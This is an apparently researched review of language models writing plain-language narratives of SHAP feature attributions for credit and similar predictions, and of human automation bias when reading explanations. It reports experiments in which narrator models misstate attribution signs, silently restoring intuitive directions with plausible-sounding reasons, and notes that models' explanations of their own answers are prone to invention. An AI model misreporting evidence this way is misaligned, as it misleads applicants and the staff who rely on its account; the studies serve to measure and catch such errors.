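# Rationalization and overreliance in language-model explanations of machine-learning predictions

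## How a prediction becomes a written explanation

Banks, schools and employers use machine-learning models to score people. A bank's model may take in the length of a loan, the applicant's savings and a dozen other facts, and return the estimated probability that the applicant will not repay, with no explanation. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such outputs understandable, have built methods that split a prediction into the contribution of each fact. But an entry such as +0.12 in a table of contributions means little to a rejected loan applicant, so since 2023 researchers have been giving these tables to large language models to write up as a few paragraphs of plain prose.

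The prose is easier to read than the table, but it can mislead in ways the table cannot. A language model may misreport which facts affected the prediction, or in which direction, so that the explanation sounds more sensible than the numbers it describes. It may also report everything correctly and still make a wrong prediction sound well-founded. Whether these explanations lead people to accept predictions they should doubt is a separate question.

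The predictor is the model whose output needs explaining, often a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. The predictor's inputs are called features, and a feature attribution is a number for how far one feature pushed the prediction up or down. The narrator is the language model that receives the attributions in a prompt and writes a text for the reader, called the narrative.

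### From a prediction to attributions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the most used attribution method. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for this applicant and the prediction one would expect knowing nothing about the applicant.

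Write F for the set of features and v(T) for the predictor's expected output when only the features in the subset T are known. The attribution of feature i is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(|F|-|T|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in expected output when feature i becomes known in addition to those in T. The fraction weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order of revealing the features. The resulting attributions add up to the prediction f(x) minus the base value φ₀, which is the expected output with no features known. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

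$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-\phi_0$$

This example of the arithmetic uses an invented applicant and invented numbers. The predictor uses three features, which for this applicant are a loan term of 48 months, savings of €400, and no checking account at the bank. When no features are known, the expected probability of non-payment is 0.30. It is 0.46 when only the term is known, 0.38 when only the savings are known, and 0.23 when only the lack of an account is known. With two features known, it is 0.62 for term and savings, 0.39 for term and account, and 0.31 for savings and account. With all three known, it is 0.55, the actual prediction.

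The term adds 0.16 when the savings are unknown and 0.24 when they are known. The formula weights the four possible cases by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the term's attribution is 0.16/3 + 0.24/6 + 0.16/6 + 0.24/3 = 0.20. The same calculation gives +0.12 for the savings and −0.07 for the missing account. The three attributions sum to 0.25, which equals 0.55 minus 0.30, as local accuracy requires.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions: absent features get zero, and a feature's attribution doesn't fall when its contribution to the output grows or stays the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the proof holds for a given function v, and that the choice of v changes the attributions. Suppose the applicant's savings are unknown. One could average over the savings of people who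 also asked for 48-month loans, or over the savings of all applicants. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the first kind of average and often approximate it by the second, which is safe only if the features are independent. If people who want long loans tend to have little saved, the two averages will differ. A SHAP table can therefore be a questionable account of the predictor even before a language model explains it. The table also describes only the predictor, so the −0.07 means that the predictor lowers its estimate for people without an account, but doesn't explain why such people might repay.

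### From attributions to a narrative

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained random forests on four public datasets. One of these, German Credit, records 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. They computed SHAP values for people with an unfavourable prediction and gave five language models a separate prompt for each person.

The prompt describes the data and explains what a SHAP value is. It lists the applicant's features next to the averages among accepted applicants, states the predicted probability and the threshold for refusal, and gives the three features with the largest absolute SHAP values. The narrator must then tell the applicant, in at most 250 words, why the bank denied the loan, how each of the three features contributed, and what to do next, without giving the SHAP values. A reader of the explanation therefore sees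 only three of the seventeen features the predictor used, without their SHAP values, and cannot check that the contributions add up.

Van den Bulck and colleagues include a narrative, written by claude-sonnet-4-6, which tells an applicant that the predictor put the credit risk at 70%, against a threshold of 25%. It lists the 48-month term as the strongest factor and a low checking balance as the second. It then states that the applicant's credit history, which the dataset labels "critical", worked in the applicant's favour. The attribution for this feature was indeed favourable, and the narrative reports it unchanged, even though it sounds like a mistake.

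### Scoring a narrative against its attributions

Agreement between a narrative and the attributions in its prompt is called faithfulness. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, measure it with a second language model, which reads the finished narrative and extracts three things for each feature: the value stated, the sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction), and the rank in order of importance. A program compares these with the original table. Value, sign and rank accuracy all have the same form:

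$$XA=\frac{\sum_{x_j\neq\varnothing}\delta(x_j,x_j^*)}{n-\sum_{x_j=\varnothing}1}$$

Here n is the number of features extracted from the narrative, x_j is the narrative's entry for feature j, and x_j* is the correct entry. The symbol δ equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise, and ∅ marks an entry that the narrative does not state. The score is the share of stated entries that are correct.

For the invented applicant, a faithful narrative could read:

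> The model estimated a 55% risk that you will not repay the loan. The 48-month term raised that estimate the most. Your savings of €400 also raised it. Not having a checking account with the bank lowered it slightly.

A second version flips one sign and swaps two ranks:

> The model estimated a 55% risk that you will not repay the loan. The main reason was your low savings of €400. The 48-month term added to the risk. The estimate rose further because you have no checking account with the bank, which leaves it without a record of how you manage money.

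| | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful version | 3/3 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Altered version | 3/3 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% | 1/3 = 33% |

The altered version reads at least as well as the faithful one. Its scores need careful interpretation. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues warn that a single swap counts as two rank errors, so rank accuracy falls furthest even though the swap is arguably the lesser fault. The flipped sign would do more damage, since it tells the applicant that a point in their favour counted against them. Vagueness does not lower the scores. If the narrator had left out the €400, value accuracy would be 2/2, still 100%. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore record separately whether a narrative mentions each of the top features. They also checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct, which is good enough for comparing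 narrators but not for certifying a single letter to a customer.

Faithfulness in this sense means only that the narrative matches the table of SHAP values. If those values describe the predictor inaccurately, a faithful narrative will too. Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds to a reader.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked 20 people to rate the plausibility and factual correctness of explanations of loan and diabetes predictions. Each rater compared answers by an OpenAI model with answers from fixed templates, and was told to count any information that was not in the supplied context as incorrect, however believable. Raters found the language model's answers more plausible. Experts rated them less factually correct than the template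 answers, while lay raters rated them more correct. This split is consistent with lay readers mistaking fluency for accuracy, but the evidence is weak because agreement on factual correctness was close to chance even among the three most consistent raters in each group.

### Restating the attributions and adding reasons

Analysts in lending and fraud detection wrote these narratives by hand before language models did. The first automatic versions used small language models trained only to summarize attribution tables. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) introduced the current practice, which they called SHAPstories, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 the applicant's features and SHAP values and asked for a "plausible, fluent story" about why the predictive model could have made its prediction. The story had to cover only the most important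 features, use at most eight sentences and end with a summary, partly because short texts with a summary can be more persuasive. Later systems, such as Explingo, added an automatic grader.

Their printed loan example contains a value error. The predictor rejected an unemployed 27-year-old. In the story, the applicant lives "in their own house", but the table lists rented housing.

Lay respondents still called the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases, and data scientists in 77.8%. The lay respondents saw the features and the story but no SHAP values, so they could not have noticed a wrong sign or rank, and their answers measure only plausibility. The data scientists saw the SHAP plot, and five objected that the stories went further than the evidence, with one writing of "postulating beyond the facts".

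A further survey of 68 people tested comprehension. With a story, 83.8% of respondents chose the best one-sentence summary of why an applicant received a given rating, compared with 33.8% with a SHAP plot. The advantage shrank to 16 percentage points on a question about changes in the features, and to a statistically insignificant 6 points on matching a statement to the explanation. When respondents played a bank employee and made the credit decision themselves, 44.1% agreed with the predictor under either format. Martens and colleagues have good evidence that stories help people grasp the gist of an explanation, but they did not test whether stories help people catch a wrong prediction.

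The data scientists' complaint points to a real difference among these texts. Some only restate the attributions, for example by saying that the 48-month term raised the estimate most. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these texts descriptions and keep the word "narrative" for those that link features to the decision by cause and effect, such as one saying that the term raised the estimate because a longer loan leaves more time for something to go wrong. (In the wider sense used so far, both are narratives.) The narrator adds this reason from its general knowledge. Nothing in the SHAP table supports or contradicts it, and it may not correspond to anything in how the predictor works.

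The prompts often ask for these clauses, so it would be wrong to treat them as lapses by the narrator. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instruct the narrator to insert short suggestions about why a feature could have contributed as it did. They call these suggestions assumptions and class them under plausibility, not faithfulness. Van den Bulck and colleagues ask the narrator which features mattered most "and why". Feustel and colleagues instead tell their model to rely only on the information in the prompt.

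Value, sign and rank accuracy do not cover the added reasons. The claude-sonnet-4-6 narrative scored 100% on all three, yet it says that a low checking balance "signals limited financial cushion", which is common sense about banking rather than a finding about the random forest. It also includes advice to ask for a term closer to 18 months. SHAP values cannot show that this would work, because they measure the effect of knowing the actual term compared with not knowing it. Getting the prediction for an 18-month loan would require running the predictor again.

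### Who receives the narratives

The explanations are mostly intended for the people a decision affects, such as loan applicants, employees and students. They are also meant for staff who act on predictions. Several of the data scientists in the SHAPstories survey thought they would be useful for explaining outputs to business colleagues or wording a rejection to a customer.

European law gives some of these readers a right to an explanation. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already requires concise information in clear and plain language, which Martens and colleagues cite as a reason for using narratives. Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further, according to a law firm's copy of the provision, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. It covers anyone subject to a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III,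 which includes uses in credit scoring, education and employment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The wording does not mention feature attributions, or any test that an explanation agrees with them.

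As of December 2026, the right formally applies, but it is at least arguable that a refused applicant cannot yet rely on it. *Article 113* of the Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, which the amended timetable does not postpone. However, the right attaches only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July after delays in technical standards and national oversight. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the same date.

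### Rationalization and overreliance

Rationalization means producing sensible-sounding reasons for an output instead of reporting or questioning what produced it. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Both the narrator and the reader can rationalize or overrely.

The altered loan narrative shows rationalization by a narrator. The attribution for the missing account counted in the applicant's favour, but the text gives a reasonable banker's argument that it counted against the applicant. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a plausible falsehood. Real narrators also produce them. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues deliberately flipped the attribution signs in the prompt, the narratives often reverted to the intuitive signs.

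Overreliance by a narrator is harder to see because the prompt presents the decision as settled and instructs the narrator to explain it. The German Credit predictor had a test accuracy of 0.76, so roughly one prediction in four was wrong, but the prompt doesn't indicate which ones. (Martens and colleagues told GPT-4 whether each prediction was correct, but nobody has that information about a new applicant.) A narrative can therefore score 100% for faithfulness and still support a mistaken refusal.

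The discussion so far concerns a language model explaining another model's output. A language model can also explain its own answers, but we can't assume that results from one setting hold in the other. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) distinguish interpreting a language model from using one to explain something else, and they warn that a model's after-the-fact explanations of its own answers are very prone to invention. When the predictor is a separate model, anyone can compare the narrative with the attribution table. A model's explanation of its own answer comes with no such table, so researchers have to test it in other ways, such as altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

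The familiar worry about readers is overreliance, where someone accepts a wrong prediction because the narrative is convincing. Readers also rationalize. In another of their surveys, Martens and colleagues showed people photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled and asked for a two-line explanation of what had gone wrong. The 82 respondents whose answers counted took 68 seconds on average. One photograph showed a lighthouse that the classifier had labelled a missile, and a respondent explained that its horizontal orientation made it look like a missile heading through clouds.

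## Rationalization and overreliance in people who read model explanations

The respondent who explained why a lighthouse looked like a missile had only a photograph and a wrong label. Researchers studied how people treat automated advice long before language models wrote explanations, and more recently they have studied how people read attribution charts and highlighted text. These studies allow a comparison between people and language models, and they show that readers can persuade themselves to accept a bad prediction even without a fluent written explanation.

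### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it independently. It can lead a loan officer to refuse a sound applicant because the software wrongly scored them as risky, which is an error of commission, or to overlook a forged payslip because the software raised no warning, which is an error of omission.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that attention plays the central role. Complacency, the related failure to monitor a system closely enough, appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Experts show both complacency and automation bias. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and according to the review, training, instructions and working in a team do not prevent automation bias.

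This is discouraging for a bank that hopes to solve the problem with a paragraph in the staff manual. Explanations seem like a better remedy because they give the officer something to check, but they can only work that way if people pay attention to an explanation's content, not just its presence.

### Explanations without information

The classic evidence that people may not attend to the content of a reason is Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university copier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a placebic one ("because I have to make copies"), which has the form of a reason but gives the listener no information. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than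 the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when agreeing took little effort, but had no effect when it took more. Langer and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people follow a familiar script ("favour plus reason, so comply") until the effort makes them think.

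The result is less certain than its fame suggests. The small-favour groups had 15 or 16 people each, so the gap between 60% and 93% amounts to five people. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), pools the small and large favours and finds a difference of 12.5 percentage points between the placebic reason and no reason, with a standard error of about 11. The theory predicts no effect for large favours, so pooling is a harsh test of it. But *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two further copier experiments, with 42 and 96 people, that also failed to replicate the original result. In another of the paper's experiments, people agreed less often when the reason was "I don't want to wait" than when it was "I feel really sick", so they must have taken in what the experimenter said.

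Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the test to software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Four of the ten people who saw real explanations chose it, as did four of the ten who saw placebic ones, such as a note that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". None of the ten who saw no explanations chose it. Trust ratings were also similar for real and placebic explanations, and mostly higher than without any.

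These groups are very small, and the placebic text also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the pseudo-explanation did. Still, Eiband and colleagues reasonably conclude that a study cannot show whether an explanation's content made the difference if it compares the explanation only with no explanation. Researchers have since run similar placebo tests with language models as the readers.

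Plausible but uninformative explanations sometimes fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of AI predictions. Some participants saw "bogus explanations", which had high plausibility and low faithfulness. Participants leaned towards their own intuitions, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI. Perhaps this is because far more people have opinions about pop songs than about whether a 48-month loan will go bad.

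### Data scientists and faulty charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested 11 data scientists at a large technology company, who should be harder to fool than library visitors because they build models professionally. Each received a census dataset, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and charts explaining the model. Five had SHAP charts, and the other six had charts from a generalized additive model (GAM), a type of model simple enough to show each feature's effect as a curve.

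The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. As a result, predicted income rose sharply at age 38. They then asked questions that should have revealed each problem, such as how age related to income, and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

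Even so, the participants found only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Ten of the 11 recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. The questions pointed towards both of these problems. The other four were flaws in the data that participants had to notice in the charts, and they did so in only 11 of 44 opportunities. Four people noticed the false 38-year-olds, and one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

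Some of them noticed the oddity and explained it away. One participant observed that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, then wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another checked with a statistical test and reported, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But the test used the same corrupted data, so its agreement with SHAP was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The tools' reputation also reassured people. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

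A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience then tested whether the content of the charts mattered. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared most important and vice versa.

People who saw the scrambled charts were clearly less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Few participants in any group did so. The groups also did not differ in their willingness to deploy the model. Overall, about two thirds of participants rated it as ready for use, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave it a low rating.

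The written answers show how some participants overcame their doubts. One with a scrambled SHAP chart went through a person's education, job, marriage and race and concluded that the combination "indicates high income which makes actual sense". Another, with an accurate chart, approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people "since they are more likely to inherit assets". The participant added the inheritance explanation, much as narrators add causes to attributions. Others objected, including one who asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?"

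The steady deployment ratings are weaker evidence of carelessness than they appear. Rearranging the names made the explanation wrong but did not change the model, which had a test accuracy of about 90%. A participant who trusted the performance figures over a strange chart had a defensible reason to support deployment, although every participant could have found the planted data errors.

The survey does show that people were relying on charts they could not read. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score on a single-prediction chart represented, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. People with more machine-learning experience had less confidence in the explanations and the models. Experience accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence, respectively (correlations of −0.17 and −0.27), although Kaur and colleagues call these correlations strong.

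### Settling for a plausible answer

Everyone in the survey saw some kind of chart, so the survey could not show whether people would have done better without them. Four years later, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (*Interpretability Gone Bad*, 2024) ran an experiment with 119 practitioners that included a comparison group. They expected the charts to do harm because of bounded rationality.

Bounded rationality is the idea that people reason sensibly within limits of time, information and mental capacity. They usually "satisfice", meaning they stop at an option they consider good enough rather than compare every option to find the best. A diner who orders the most popular dish in a delivery app is satisficing, and will usually eat well. Satisficing fails when the shortcut is a poor guide to the right answer, and a clear chart may lead readers to take that kind of shortcut.

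The practitioners worked with the same census data, in which some people's ages were again falsely recorded as 38, and answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Two groups had static charts, from SHAP or a GAM. Two others had interactive dashboards, which the researchers hoped would slow people down. The comparison group had an ordinary coding notebook and had to find or write the code for most explanations.

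Some wrong answers would tempt a hurried reader. For example, one question asked what the model had predicted for a certain person, and why. One wrong answer was that the person earned less than $50,000 because they had never married, which fits a common belief about income. To find the correct answer, the reader had to add up the positive and negative contributions on the chart.

| | Minutes on the questions | Correct answers |
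|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 19.7 | 59.2% |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 44.2% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42.4% |
| Interactive dashboard for the GAM | 3.3 | 40.9% |
| Interactive dashboard with SHAP | 4.6 | 41.7% |

People with tools spent about a fifth as much time and were, in the paper's words, "17% less accurate", meaning 17 percentage points, or roughly two correct answers out of five instead of three. Practitioners with tools chose one of the plausible-sounding options 60% of the time, against 39% in the comparison group. The dashboards took more effort to use than the static charts but did not improve people's answers.

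Writing code accounts for part of the difference in time. The comparison group also had access to explanations. Its members could call up five hints and used about three on average, and the hint for the question about the unmarried person contained the chart that the other groups saw immediately. The experiment therefore shows that people who had to look for an explanation, or build one, did better than those who received it ready-made, not that people understand a model better without an explanation. This result counts against narratives, which spare the reader even the work of interpreting a chart.

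Confidence was again a poor indicator of accuracy. The more accurate participants tended to be less sure of their answers and more likely to suspect errors in the data.

### Experts and novices

In the 2024 experiment, experience with machine learning or with the tools did not predict who satisficed, so training might not prevent satisficing. Experience only made people slightly less likely to pick the answer that looked most obvious on the chart.

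Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, looked more closely at experience by having 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists think aloud while using SHAP charts to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Every participant was 30 or under, but the experts had scored higher on a test of AI knowledge and generally had more professional experience.

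Novices based their understanding on the charts. They read them closely, went back to them before answering, and made up stories that fit them. One guessed that first-class passengers survived because their part of the ship had more lifeboats. Another suggested that older passengers had failed to reach the lifeboats.

The experts began with their own hypotheses and used SHAP as an occasional check, and many dismissed it. Several blamed SHAP for faults that lay in the data or the model, and only two told these apart. Experts rationalized too, but in favour of their first impressions. "Once I look at explanations I try to justify it against my intuition," one said.

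On ten questions about the model, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. With so few people, a gap of less than one question could easily be chance, but the result counts against the idea that expertise makes people much better at reading explanations. Naqvi and colleagues conclude from comments and observed behaviour that novices over-use SHAP and experts under-use it. They did not count how often either group accepted something false, so they use "over-reliance" more loosely than this report does.

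### Judging explanations by prior belief

The expert who tested explanations against intuition was showing belief bias, which psychologists have studied for decades. It is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion rather than by its logic. For example, if all birds are animals and no animal can fly, then no bird can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats, which has a believable conclusion.

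González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) showed in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* how this bias can distort tests of explanations. In a common test, people guess what a model will output, on the assumption that anyone who can do so understands the model. But if the model is usually right, people can succeed by working out the right answer themselves.

The researchers therefore included a deliberately bad model. It was supposed to answer questions about short passages, but they had trained it to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Participants saw the model's answer after every guess, but without explanations they still predicted the bad model's answer only 16% of the time. They gave the true answer 48% of the time, so they kept answering the question instead of predicting the model's answer.

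Highlighting the ten words that had most influenced the model helped participants a great deal here. They guessed its answer 58% or 69% of the time, depending on the method used to choose the words. The method that did slightly better with a good model did worse than the other with the bad one. A study that uses only accurate models can therefore favour the wrong kind of explanation, because it partly measures how much the model agrees with the people reading the explanations.

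Prior belief may also affect how much people like an explanation. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. Most also saw an explanation, usually highlighted words in the source text. People found highlights chosen by humans more helpful than those chosen by algorithms. Explanations from a method called integrated gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust. The people who saw them performed best, but the differences in performance between groups were not statistically significant.

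Pafla and colleagues suggest that people approve of an explanation when the highlighted words match their own sense of what is relevant. They call this "explanation confirmation bias". This is an interpretation, as the experiment did not isolate the effect of matching. If it is right, the explanations people like best are the most likely to make them miss an error. Across the study, people who trusted the AI more did worse. This was partly a result of the design, since distrust helps when half the answers are wrong.

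### Wrong advice and the cost of checking

Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied whether people accept wrong advice more often when it comes with an explanation. They used highlighted text in a classification task and explanations written by experts in a multiple-choice task. According to Pafla and colleagues' summary of the results, explanations could make people more likely to accept the AI's predictions, whether or not the predictions were correct. Kaur and colleagues (2024) add that participants took the mere existence of an explanation as a sign that the model was accurate.

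A useful explanation should make readers accept more of a predictor's right predictions and fewer of its wrong ones. An explanation that makes them accept more of both has only increased their trust in the predictor, without helping them tell which predictions are right. This general rise in acceptance is easy to mistake for a benefit, because if the predictor is right three times out of four, people who accept more of its predictions will usually make better decisions than they would by guessing.

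Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) dispute that explanations must have this effect. In their view, people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit, so an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. They tested this with mazes, varying the difficulty of the explanations and how much people earned for good performance, and found that overreliance could fall. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check, since anyone can trace it and see whether it runs into a wall.

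This account fits much of the evidence from the other experiments. The practitioners in the 2024 study received the same $25 gift card however well they answered, and had to interpret charts that most people in the earlier survey could not read, so they had little reason to check and no easy way to do it. In the experiment by González and colleagues, the highlighted words pointed almost directly to the bad model's simple rule, and people used them well. Kaur and colleagues (2024) accept that a different task or better incentives might have changed their results.

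The maze result may not carry over to credit scoring. Fok and Weld, whom Pafla and colleagues cite, argue that feature attributions typically do not let a decision maker verify a recommendation. A loan officer can use a SHAP table to see that the 48-month term raised the predicted risk. To find out whether the prediction is right, the officer needs other evidence about the applicant, and the table does not make that evidence easier to get.

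## Narratives that misreport the attributions

Narratives usually mention the right features and quote the right values, but they sometimes give the wrong direction for a feature's effect. The wrong direction is usually the one a reader would have expected. A loan officer with a SHAP table can see which way each feature pushed the prediction, but a reader who has only the narrative must rely on it for this.

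### Copying a table and narrating it

Language models copy attribution tables extremely well. However, *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) cautions against using them to explain tabular predictions, partly on the grounds that they break numbers into text tokens, which loses information about magnitude.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two predictors of loan default. They gave three language models the features of each loan, already ranked by importance, and asked them to return the ranked list. Half of the loans were ones the predictor had misclassified. The only mistake in 3,000 outputs was a feature name with "Months" in place of "Years".

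This task was easy because the models did not have to report signs, write prose or give reasons. Geng and colleagues then removed the ranking and asked the models to work out the four most important features. On average, only 6% to 23% of the features they chose were in the actual top four, depending on the language model and the predictor. Picking four of the 24 features at random would give 17%. Geng and colleagues think the language models relied on general beliefs about credit. If so, those beliefs are a poor guide to what a particular predictor does.

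A narrator has the attributions in its prompt and general beliefs from its training. It has to report the attributions while using those beliefs to make them sound reasonable, and the beliefs can alter what it reports. *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models* (Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in narratives about US mortgages, which reliably named the influential factors but were less reliable about the direction of their influence.

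### The flipped-sign test

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration of such misreporting in 2024. They needed a dependable way to read hundreds of narratives, so they first tested their extractor, gpt-4o. They shuffled the SHAP values among the features before generating 60 narratives, which made each narrative almost certain to disagree with the original table. The extractor flagged all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives that members of the research team had written from correct tables. Seven of those eight contained a mistake or an ambiguous statement, so the extractor wrongly flagged one of the 53 sound narratives.

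This validation cannot show that gpt-4o records a counterintuitive sign correctly, because the extractor was counted as correct if it found any error of rank or sign, and shuffling the values nearly always changes the ranks. gpt-4o might read that past failures improved a student's chances and record the opposite, which is the same error the researchers wanted to find in narrators.

For the main test they used three datasets: German Credit, records of Portuguese students who passed or failed, and football matches in which the predictor guessed whether a team would win the Man of the Match award. They took 20 predictions from each and gave the narrators the four most important features. They first reversed the order of importance and flipped every feature's sign, so a narrator might have to explain why scoring goals had hurt a team's chances.

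The researchers scored the narratives against the original tables, so a narrator that copied the corrupted table exactly would score zero. With correct tables, the narrators got at most about 4% of signs wrong, so ordinary errors should have restored about 4% of the flipped signs.

| Narrator | Signs correct with the true table | Original signs restored with the flipped table |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 98–99% | 29–31% |
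| Llama 3 70B | 96% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98–99% | 24–27% |
| Mistral Large | 98–100% | 15–18% |

The ranges cover four runs of about 240 signs each, so a model making only careless errors would have restored about ten signs per run. Mistral Large restored around 40, and gpt-4o and Llama restored more than 70 in most runs.

The narrators followed the false order of importance almost completely, with rank accuracies of 1% to 6%. They departed from the table mainly where it contradicted common sense, such as where it implied that scoring goals hurts a football team. Common sense is less help with the order of importance, since few people have a firm view on whether absences matter more than going out. It is unknown whether people would have departed from the table more or less often, because the human writers saw only correct tables.

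The student data support this reading, though less strongly than they first seem to. The restored signs clustered on the number of classes a student had failed in the past, the feature whose flipped effect is hardest to justify. The corrections also went in the intuitive direction, but Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues warn against making much of that. A student with many past failures will usually have an unfavourable attribution for them. Flipping makes it favourable, so any mistake the narrator then makes about the sign can only turn it unfavourable again. Even a narrator that made mistakes at random would therefore seem to be correcting towards common sense. The frequency of the corrections and their clustering on past failures are better evidence.

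Careful instructions help narrators report signs correctly. With correct tables, a long prompt that told the narrators to attend to rank and sign gave sign accuracies of 96% to 99%, compared with 77% to 92% for a short prompt with the same data. But instructions don't guarantee this, particularly for small models. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter narrator the four main drivers of a credit prediction with their signs, and asked for two or three sentences. In the case they audited, the narrator reversed three of the four signs.

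Pratama and Tseng trace the failure partly to unstable attributions, since the sign for a feature such as income was almost as likely to be positive as negative across applicants. This explains little, because a sensible predictor would lower the risk for high earners and raise it for low earners, and the prompt stated the sign for the applicant in question. But the variation does make fixed expectations dangerous, since a narrator that always described income as lowering the risk would be wrong about nearly half of the applicants.

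### Why the strained reasons escaped detection

If a narrator does follow an absurd table, it has to give absurd reasons, and one might hope to detect those automatically. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to do this with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. For a text of N tokens it is

$$PPL=\Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{N-1}p_i\Bigr)^{-1/N}$$

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 90 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 90 equally likely tokens. A small Llama model gave "Exercise is unhealthy" almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

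The method passed a first trial, in which the researchers rewrote 47 of the narrators' reasons by hand to make them unreasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of the reasons and fell slightly for the other five.

The perplexity measure failed on the flipped tables. The reasons in those narratives should have had higher perplexity than the reasons in ordinary ones, but the average fell for Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large. For the other two narrators, it rose in some runs and fell in others. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) reports a later pilot experiment in which perplexity was also uninformative.

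Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that a narrator finds wording that makes an odd effect plausible, whereas a person making test sentences might simply negate the ordinary reason. For example, a narrator asked why past failures should help a student could write that setbacks often teach people to work harder. That sentence is plausible in itself but explains the student's prediction badly, which perplexity cannot detect because it is calculated without reference to the prediction. If the narrator has instead restored the original sign without saying so, its reason will be an ordinary one, and perplexity will not reveal the change either.

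### Plausible falsehoods about real predictions

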